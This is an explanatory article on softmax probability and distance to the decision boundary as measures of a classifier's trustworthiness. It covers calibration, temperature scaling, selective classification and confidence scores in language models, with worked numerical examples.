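# Softmax probability and distance to the decision boundary as measures of a classifier's trustworthiness

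## Classifier scores, decision boundaries and trust in a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people who deploy them often use one of two quantities to decide whether to trust a single prediction. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the value, between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to the class it predicts. The distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to the input, or to the network's internal features, that changes the predicted class.

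*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes it as standard practice to judge a prediction's trustworthiness by softmax values for neural networks and by distance to the decision boundary for support vector machines. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the most common proxy for trustworthiness. The idea predates deep learning. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) begins its short history with Chow's 1970 work on the costs of refusing to classify, and includes a 1989 attempt by LeCun and colleagues to reject inputs according to a neural network's top output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the MSP the baseline for comparing newer methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

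### From a photograph to a label

A network is given a photograph of a cat to label as cat, dog or fox. It first turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that training has tuned to help separate the classes. For small colour images, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses a network that produces 512 features per image. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. This sum is the class's logit, or raw score, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

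Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive values that sum to 1:

softmax value of a class = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

Suppose the photograph gets logits of 3, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | e^(logit) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The label is "cat" and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.844. The logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, is 2. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it never changes the label, but it discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 103, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

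If someone gradually edits the photograph to look more like a dog, the cat logit falls and the dog logit rises until they are equal. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. The top two softmax values are also equal there, so the MSP cannot be above 0.5. With logits of 2, 2 and 0, for example, it is 0.468.

Both scores therefore mark an input on the boundary as doubtful. Away from the boundary, they are less closely related. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) reports an average distance to the boundary of 5 in the feature space of one image model with 768 features. Any image at least 5.07 from the boundary is guaranteed an MSP of at least 90%, and any image within 0.42 has an MSP of at most 60%. Between those distances, the MSP may be high or low.

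### What "black box" leaves visible

The scores a user can compute depend on how much of the classifier they can see. The term "black box" has no settled meaning, so it is safer to state what is visible. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues use "black-box" access to mean that a user can choose inputs and observe outputs. They call access to sampling probabilities "grey-box" and full access to weights, internal activations and gradients "white-box". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) sets the same limit on black-box access for language models. But *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) and *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) count a model as a black box even when its class probabilities are visible.

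| What the user sees | What the user can compute |
|---|---|
| Label only | An estimate of the distance to the decision boundary in input space, at the cost of many queries |
| Label and all softmax values | MSP and logit margin |
| Features, logits and weights | Both of these, distances in feature space, and a faster search for the boundary using gradients |

The logit margin appears in the middle row because it can be calculated from softmax values, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two. For the cat photograph, 0.844 ÷ 0.114 is about 7.4, whose natural logarithm is about 2. The label-only estimate takes more work. A program finds an altered input that gets a different label, then moves that input along the boundary to bring it closer to the original. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the resulting distance instead of confidence to infer whether an example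 was in a model's training data.

Commercial services differ in which scores they return. In the example in AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, Amazon's image labeller returns "lighthouse" with a confidence of 98.46, "rock" with 79.21 and "sea" with 75.06. These add up to far more than 100, so they cannot be softmax values over competing classes. Among language model providers, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens (words or pieces of words), OpenAI returned none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic had never returned any.

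Some services let a user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token before the model answers, which can reveal probabilities that the service hides. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this for questions with two possible answers, A and B. The probability of A is at least 90% exactly when A's logit exceeds B's by at least ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. So the user subtracts 2.2 from A's logit and asks the question. If the model still answers A, the hidden probability of A was at least 90%. This assumes that the model can only answer A or B and always gives the answer with the higher logit. Each query shows only whether the probability reaches one threshold, but repeated queries with different constants would narrow down the probability itself.

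### Four things that go by the name of trust

Asking whether to "trust" a prediction can mean asking if the prediction is correct, if the model is reliable on inputs of this kind, if a person believes the prediction, or if a person acts on it. Trustworthiness is the model's reliability for the purpose at hand, trust is a person's belief in the prediction, and reliance is a person's action based on it.

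In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a stated expectation such as "this model's diagnoses are correct", and argue that trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, uses Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude towards an agent's help when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because an attitude cannot be observed directly, trust is better measured with questionnaires, whereas reliance can be observed in behaviour.

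A classifier can be accurate on held-out data without being trustworthy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. Its predictions relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them labelled "Atheism". A given prediction could well be right, but there is no reason to expect the classifier to work on messages from elsewhere.

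Something as superficial as a well-designed interface can also lead users to trust a model, whether or not it is trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller point out that making the model worse would not reduce this trust. They call such trust unwarranted, even when the model is good.

Hospitals offer examples of the remaining pairs. A physician may disbelieve a correct diagnosis because the patient's symptoms look unusual. Another may act on an incorrect diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this over-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*; rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A hospital may own a reliable system that nobody acts on because hospital rules require a human reading. A physician with no colleague to ask may accept a diagnosis while doubting it, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust".

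Someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will do well on average, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is not telling good advice from bad. A score for each prediction seems like the natural remedy, provided it separates right predictions from wrong ones.

### Measuring a score on ten predictions

Misclassification detection uses a score to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. The ten invented predictions below are in order of maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the cat photograph is E.

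| Prediction | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. Two right predictions score higher than C, six score higher than H, and all seven score higher than J. Prediction I ties with H, which counts as one half under the rule in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). The total is 15.5 out of 21, an AUROC of 74%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

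AUROC involves no threshold, but a working system needs one. Selective classification means accepting the predictions whose score passes a threshold and handing the rest to a person or another system. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes its performance by coverage, the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted. With a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts A to G. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is one in seven, or 14%, compared with 30% if the system accepted everything. It flags H, I and J, two of which are wrong, so precision among flagged cases is 67%.

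Raising the threshold does not always reduce selective risk. At 0.90 the system accepts only A to D. Coverage drops to 40% and selective risk rises to 25%, because the system still accepts the confident error C but now rejects three correct predictions. Only a threshold above 0.95 removes C, and it leaves just two predictions. Both are correct, but the true error rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence) according to the standard statistical bound, which Gogulapati also uses to set thresholds.

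Precision also depends heavily on how common errors are, which is one reason Hendrycks and Gimpel give for not relying on AUROC alone. Suppose the classifier were much more accurate, with every correct prediction in the table occurring ten times and the same three errors. The AUROC would still be 74%, but at a threshold of 0.70 the system would flag ten copies of I along with H and J. Precision would fall from 67% to 17%, and a reviewer would spend most of their time checking correct predictions.

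None of these measures requires the MSP to be a true probability. Squaring every score in the table would not change their order or the AUROC, and an adjusted threshold would accept the same predictions. Geifman and El-Yaniv also point out that selection needs a sound ranking, which is separate from calibration, or whether predictions made at 0.84 are right 84% of the time. The same calculations apply to detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Familiar inputs replace right predictions, and OOD inputs replace wrong ones.

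### The argument for the two scores

The case for judging a prediction by its MSP or its distance to the decision boundary rests on four premises:

1. A higher score means that the prediction is more likely to be right.
2. The score falls on unfamiliar inputs.
3. The score is hard to mislead.
4. People's trust follows the score, or should.

The claim about correctness is intuitive because inputs near the boundary tend to resemble two classes at once, and a little noise can flip their label, so errors should be more common there. Yet Jiang and colleagues warn that even the ranking of scores may be unreliable, so that a higher score need not mean a better chance of being right. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* illustrates this with misclassified points that have crossed the boundary and still get a high MSP.

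Unfamiliar inputs need a separate premise because the ten predictions above could all have come from the same source as the training data, and deployed systems also receive other inputs. Ideally, a photograph of a truck would give none of the three animal classes a much higher probability than the other two, but the softmax formula doesn't ensure this. The three probabilities must sum to 1 whatever the picture shows, and there is no "none of these" class.

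An attacker can also alter an input so that a wrong prediction gets a high score. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) lists vulnerability to such attacks among the known drawbacks of softmax-based scores, along with poor calibration, inconsistent ranking and weakness under shifts in the data.

The premise that people's trust follows the score they are shown matters only for some uses. A system that automatically routes low-scoring cases to a specialist doesn't need it. Jiang and colleagues also suggest showing trust scores directly to users, and the result then depends on how users respond. Experiments can test whether users' trust follows a displayed score, but whether it should depends on the other three premises, since a person who follows a misleading score will trust the wrong predictions.

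## What the maximum softmax probability measures

Training a network does not force its softmax values to match real frequencies, so an MSP of 0.844 for "cat" usually does not mean there is an 84.4% chance that the photograph shows a cat. If the MSP were an accurate probability, it would be the ideal score for deciding which predictions to accept. It can still be useful, because ranking predictions sensibly is much easier than getting their probabilities right.

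### Entropy and the probability gap

The MSP is only one of the softmax values, and two related scores use more of them. The probability gap is the highest softmax value minus the second highest. (The logit margin is the same subtraction done before softmax.) Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes:

entropy = −(sum over all classes of p × ln p), where p is the softmax value of the class

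Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability. The cat photograph has a probability gap of 0.730 and an entropy of 0.52, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

All three scores rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes, but the orders can differ when there are three or more, as these two invented predictions show.

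| Prediction | Softmax values | MSP | Probability gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Q | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

P and Q have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP). P is more doubtful when measured by the gap between its top two classes, which are almost level, but Q is more doubtful when measured by entropy, because its probability is spread over three classes.

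Choosing between the MSP and entropy has made little difference in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a score that ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and its results closely matched those of the MSP. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found no general advantage for entropy-based scores over a softmax baseline.

### Chow's rule

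If softmax values were the true class probabilities, 84.4% of all photographs like this one would show cats, and the chance of error would be 1 − MSP, or 15.6%. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out the best way to use such probabilities.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and handing a case to a person has a loss of c. Accepting a prediction then has an average loss of 1 − MSP, so the system should accept whenever the MSP is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses an example where c is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.8, and the cat photograph would pass. Only the side of the threshold matters, so MSPs of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

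Rejecting the predictions with the lowest MSPs also gives the fewest errors on average at any given coverage. If a system accepts a prediction with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance, swapping the two keeps coverage the same and removes 0.2 errors on average. When the system already rejects the predictions with the lowest MSPs, no swap can reduce the average number of errors.

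Each further rejection is less likely to remove an error than the one before. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of Chow's trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. If a system already rejects everything with more than a 20% chance of error, its next 100 rejections remove about 20 errors. If it already rejects everything above 5%, the next 100 remove about five errors and discard about 95 correct answers.

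Even with true probabilities, some errors would go undetected. If 60% of photographs that look a certain way show cats and 40% show foxes, "cat" is the best label and will be wrong 40% of the time. No score computed from the photograph can separate these errors from the correct labels. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with a perfect ordering, in which a classifier with 70% accuracy makes no errors up to 70% coverage. They count this kind of ambiguity as one reason real systems fall short of the perfect ordering.

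According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that the probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep networks.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help if, for example, "cat" predictions with an MSP of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, while "dog" predictions with an MSP of 0.8 are right 95% of the time. A single threshold of 0.85 would accept the cat predictions and reject the more accurate dog predictions.

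Chow's rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. A classifier trained only on dogs, cats and foxes might confidently label a photograph of a wolf "dog". *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases where Chow's rule accepts inputs that the optimal rule would reject as out-of-distribution, and cases where it makes the opposite mistake.

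### Why softmax values differ from true probabilities

The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect softmax values to be accurate probabilities. Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this loss, averaged over all possible data, is lowest exactly when the network's outputs equal the true probabilities.

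But a network learns from a limited set of examples, and a large network can label nearly all of them correctly. It can then reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted label. The extra confidence is misplaced on new images, some of which the network labels incorrectly.

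Guo and colleagues saw this happen while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on unseen images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was labelling images more accurately even as its probability estimates got worse. Deeper and wider networks also tended to be more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause. Overfitting may not be the full explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily get worse as the number of parameters grows.

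A network's accuracy is a poor guide to its confidence. Multiplying all of a trained classifier's logits by ten leaves the highest logit highest, so the labels and accuracy stay the same. But the cat photograph's logits go from 3, 1 and 0 to 30, 10 and 0, which raises its MSP from 0.844 to 0.999999998. Dividing the original logits by ten also leaves every label unchanged, but lowers the photograph's MSP to 0.39.

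Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the exponential in the softmax formula makes large probabilities easy to reach, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, give an example from a network that finds biomarkers in medical notes. The network correctly marked "ER" (estrogen receptor) as a biomarker in "treated for ER positive breast carcinoma", with a probability of 1.0 (as printed). It also wrongly marked "ER" (emergency room) as a biomarker in "admitted to ER", with a probability of 0.999.

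### Good order without good probabilities

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model whose MSP is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.85 catches every error. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction an MSP of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP is useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 50%.

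Calibration lets an operator set a threshold without further data. If an MSP of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right, an operator who can tolerate a 5% chance of error on any one prediction can accept every prediction with an MSP of at least 0.95. If the score only ranks predictions well, the operator needs labelled examples to choose the threshold.

The distinction also matters when reading examples of overconfidence. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images that got MSPs of 1.0 and 0.998 from the same network. The network labelled the first correctly but got the second badly wrong, ranking the true class 27th. The correct prediction has the higher score, so a threshold of 0.999 would separate this pair, even though Akhavan Attar and colleagues treat the two scores as practically indistinguishable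 and a person looking at them would probably agree.

The logits separate the two images much more clearly. The logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all classes was 32.49 for the correct prediction and 14.08 for the wrong one. This quantity reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

### Measuring calibration

No finite set of predictions can show whether a model is perfectly calibrated, because few of them share exactly the same MSP. The usual solution is to group predictions with similar MSPs into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean MSP and its accuracy, with bins weighted by their share of the predictions.

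The ten invented predictions from the previous section can serve as an example. With bins 0.2 wide, they fall into three groups.

| MSP | Predictions | Average MSP | Accuracy | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.932 | 0.80 | 0.132 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | F, G, H, I | 0.705 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | J | 0.480 | 0.00 | 0.480 | 0.1 |

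Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives an ECE of 13.2%. This figure depends on the choice of bins, and for the same predictions it is 22.4% with bins 0.1 wide and 9.6% with a single bin. The choice matters much less with thousands of predictions, but ECE figures are comparable only between studies that used similar bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins.

They found ECEs between 4% and 10% on most of their image and text datasets. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design, even though the deeper network was more accurate.

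### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as a remedy, which reverses the multiplication of logits in the thought experiment. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the MSP of every input (unless all its logits are equal), and a temperature below 1 raises it. At T = 2, the cat photograph's logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and its MSP drops from 0.844 to 0.63.

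To choose T, the developer runs the network on labelled examples it did not train on and picks the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss. This takes a fraction of a second. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the method reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. It didn't help on a set of Reuters news stories, where the ECE was already below 1%.

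Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to Cox, who used a version of it in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little. They also prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a predicted label. Users who see only the softmax values can still apply it, because raising each value to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by T.

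The method can also go wrong when the network makes no errors on the labelled examples. The best fit is then a temperature of zero, which turns every MSP into 1. That would be right for a perfect classifier, but it is more likely that there were too few examples to include an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by not allowing temperatures below 1.

Overconfidence has persisted as networks have improved. In May 2026, Mattei and Loureiro described it as a widely reported problem in neural classifiers and temperature scaling as the most popular fix.

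More seriously, the fitted temperature suits only data like the labelled examples used to fit it. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data.

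Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classification also works less well under distribution shift. They tested networks on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital than the training data. In both cases, the networks fell further short of the perfect ordering than they had on familiar data. Choosing a new temperature could correct the average confidence, but this requires labelled examples from the new source. Because temperature has only a limited effect on the order, it can do little to restore an order that the shift has scrambled.

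### When temperature changes the order

Some calibration methods correct each MSP without reversing the order of any two predictions. Rabanser and Papernot point out that such a correction, like squaring every score, doesn't change selective accuracy. This holds provided that the correction creates no ties.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability, even though it preserves the order of the logits within each input. Here are two invented photographs, X and Y, both labelled "cat".

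| Photograph | Logits for cat, dog, fox | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| Y | 1.5, 0, −10 | 0.818 | 0.953 |

At a temperature of 1, Y has the higher score. At 0.5, X does. A formula in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows why:

MSP = 1 ÷ (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−d/T)), where d is the top logit minus the logit of the other class

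For X, the dog and fox logits are both 2 below the cat logit. For Y, dog is only 1.5 below cat, but fox is so far below that it adds almost nothing to the sum. At T = 1 the sum is 0.27 for X and 0.22 for Y, so X has the lower MSP. At T = 0.5 the sum is 0.037 for X and 0.050 for Y, so Y has the lower MSP. As the temperature approaches zero, the closest rival dominates the sum, and the MSP ranks inputs in the same order as the logit margin. With two classes there is only one rival, so the two rankings match at every temperature.

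In a four-class example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), ranking three images by maximum softmax probability gives the order A, B, C at a temperature of 1; B, A, C at 0.3; and A, C, B at 3.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration helps find errors. Rabanser and Papernot cite one study that found calibration can make selective classification worse and another that found temperature scaling can improve it. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but left the distance from the perfect ordering almost unchanged. The largest improvement came from averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which can reorder predictions much more freely.

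Extreme temperatures can make the MSP worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In an experiment in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 reduced the AUROC for this task from 84.1% to 78.9%, without any change to the networks. This is a drastic adjustment that would lower the cat photograph's MSP from 0.844 to 0.37. For milder temperatures, it is safer to measure the effect than to assume there is none. For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports its selective classification results both with and without temperature scaling.

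### Scores that round to exactly 1

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so an MSP very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. In the common 32-bit format, this happens when the logit margin is more than about 17. In the thought experiment, the cat photograph's logits of 30, 10 and 0 have a margin of 20, so its MSP would be exactly 1. Photographs with margins of 25 and 40 would also have an MSP of exactly 1, so all three would be tied even though their margins differ.

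Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits in a 16-bit format to save disk space and the MSP became much worse at detecting errors. Going back to 32 bits did not fully solve it. They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer and more accurate design.

| Network | Accuracy | MSPs affected by rounding at 32 bits | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at 32 bits | AUROC at 64 bits |
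|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94.4% | 1.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Vision transformer | 98.8% | 81.8% | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |

The vision transformer's MSP looks worse at detecting errors than the other network's when computed at 32 bits, but it is better at 64 bits. Rounding affects the more confident network more, because more of its scores are close enough to 1 to be rounded to 1. Comparisons between the MSP and newer scores can therefore make the MSP look worse than it is.

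Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or applying temperature scaling, before computing softmax. Neither step can separate scores that have already been rounded to the same value. The logit margin avoids this problem because it is a subtraction whose result never comes close to an upper limit. Rounding scores for display also creates ties. A service that reports confidence to two decimal places shows every score from 0.995 upwards as 1.00, which may include most of an accurate model's predictions.

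### Answer tokens in language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the softmax value of that letter can serve as the MSP of the answer.

Plaut and colleagues tested this on 14 language models fine-tuned for chat. They used five question sets, on subjects such as school science and common sense, and two phrasings of the instructions. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the others. But the more accurate models' answers were more likely to be correct when the MSP was higher. For the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and phrasing, compared with only 20 of 40 for the other four.

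| Model | Correct answers | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across all 14 models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.83. The link is loose, since SOLAR and Mixtral both answered more questions correctly than Llama 2 70B but had much less informative MSPs. Plaut and colleagues gave any response without a recognisable answer a score of zero and counted it as wrong. This makes the MSP look slightly more informative than it is, but such responses were rare except from the weakest models.

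In one test of whether the maximum softmax probability is useful in practice, models could decline to answer when it fell below a threshold. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost one or two points. Each model's threshold was chosen using just 20 labelled questions, and declining below it substantially increased the points earned. A sample of 20 is too small to guarantee any particular error rate, but it was enough to make the uncalibrated probabilities useful.

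The overconfidence seems to come largely from fine-tuning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that its largest models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. According to Plaut and colleagues, that finding applies to models before fine-tuning, and the one fine-tuned model in the earlier study was also badly calibrated. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

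The MSP is unusually easy to interpret on multiple-choice questions because each answer is a single token. In open-ended writing, a correct answer can start in many ways, so a low MSP on the first word may only mean that several phrasings are acceptable. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish the calibration of next-token predictions from the calibration of answers.

Research from 2025 found that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning harm calibration. Reasoning probably does so because the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the answer's letter. The letter's probability then measures how well the letter fits the preceding text, and it can be close to 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

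Plaut and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier and asked them for only the letter of the answer, with no reasoning. The test is easy to repeat on current models whose weights are public. For other models, it is possible only if the provider returns token probabilities.

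## What distance to the decision boundary measures

Distance to the decision boundary is a length, not a probability, so it cannot be miscalibrated the way a maximum softmax probability (MSP) can.

Researchers use the word "margin" for this distance and for several related quantities. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) sorts margins by whether they are measured at the network's input, in a hidden layer or at the output. The table gives four formulas that people often confuse. In the table, "length" means the square root of the sum of squares, and i is the predicted class.

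| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit margin | highest logit − second highest logit |
| Distance to a linear boundary between two classes | size of (w·x + b) ÷ length of w, where w holds the weights, x the input and b a constant |
| Distance in feature space | smallest value, over the other classes j, of (logit of i − logit of j) ÷ length of (weights of i − weights of j) |
| Distance in input space | length of the smallest change to x that changes the label (deep networks have no simpler formula) |

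### A straight boundary

Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes using weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5. For the input x = (1, 1), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 2. Positive scores mean one class and negative scores the other, so the boundary is the line where the score is 0. The input's distance from that line is the score divided by the length of w, or 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the nearest point on the line is (0.76, 0.68). Softmax turns the same score into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.881.

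Dividing w and b by ten does not move the decision boundary, so every input keeps the same predicted label and distance to the boundary, but the softmax probability falls to 0.550.

| Version | w | b | x | Score | Distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | −5 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.881 |
| w and b divided by ten | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.550 |
| Inputs in smaller units | (0.3, 0.4) | −5 | (10, 10) | 2 | 4 | 0.881 |

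The last row shows that distance also has a scale problem. Recording the same inputs in units a tenth of the size makes the distance ten times as large but leaves the probability unchanged. A distance of 0.4 can therefore be judged large or small only relative to how far apart typical inputs are.

Support vector machines made distance to the boundary a natural measure of confidence. These classifiers place a linear boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes of training examples. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) traces the use of distance as their confidence score to Fumera and Roli's 2002 work on rejecting inputs too close to the boundary. Within one such machine, the weight vector w is the same for every input, so the score, the distance and the probability all rank inputs in the same order. These rankings can differ when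 there are three or more classes.

### Distance in feature space

A deep network's final layer is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distance to this boundary as the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

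The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. The cat photograph has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. If the weight vectors for cat and dog are 1 apart and those for cat and fox are 2 apart, the dog boundary is 2 ÷ 1 = 2 away and the fox boundary is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 away. The fox boundary is nearer, even though the logit margin is the gap between cat and dog. If the weight vectors of all pairs of classes were equally far apart, the logit margin would be proportional to the distance, and both would rank all inputs identically.

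The vision transformer in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* comes close to this. The distances between the weight vectors of its ten classes range only from 0.876 to 0.9692, so its logit margin is always the distance to the boundary multiplied by a number in that range.

These numbers also limit the MSP. For a given logit margin m, the MSP is lowest when all nine rival classes tie for second place, which gives e^m ÷ (e^m + 9). It is highest when eight of the nine rivals have negligible probability, which gives e^m ÷ (e^m + 1). Using 0.876 times the distance as m in the first formula and 0.9692 times the distance in the second gives these limits:

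| Distance in feature space | MSP at least | MSP at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 72% |
| 3 | 61% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| 8 | 99% | 99.96% |

An image at the average distance of 5 must have a high MSP. At a distance of 3, one image could have an MSP of 61% and another 95%, depending on how close the other eight classes are. Distance in feature space therefore contains much the same information as the logits.

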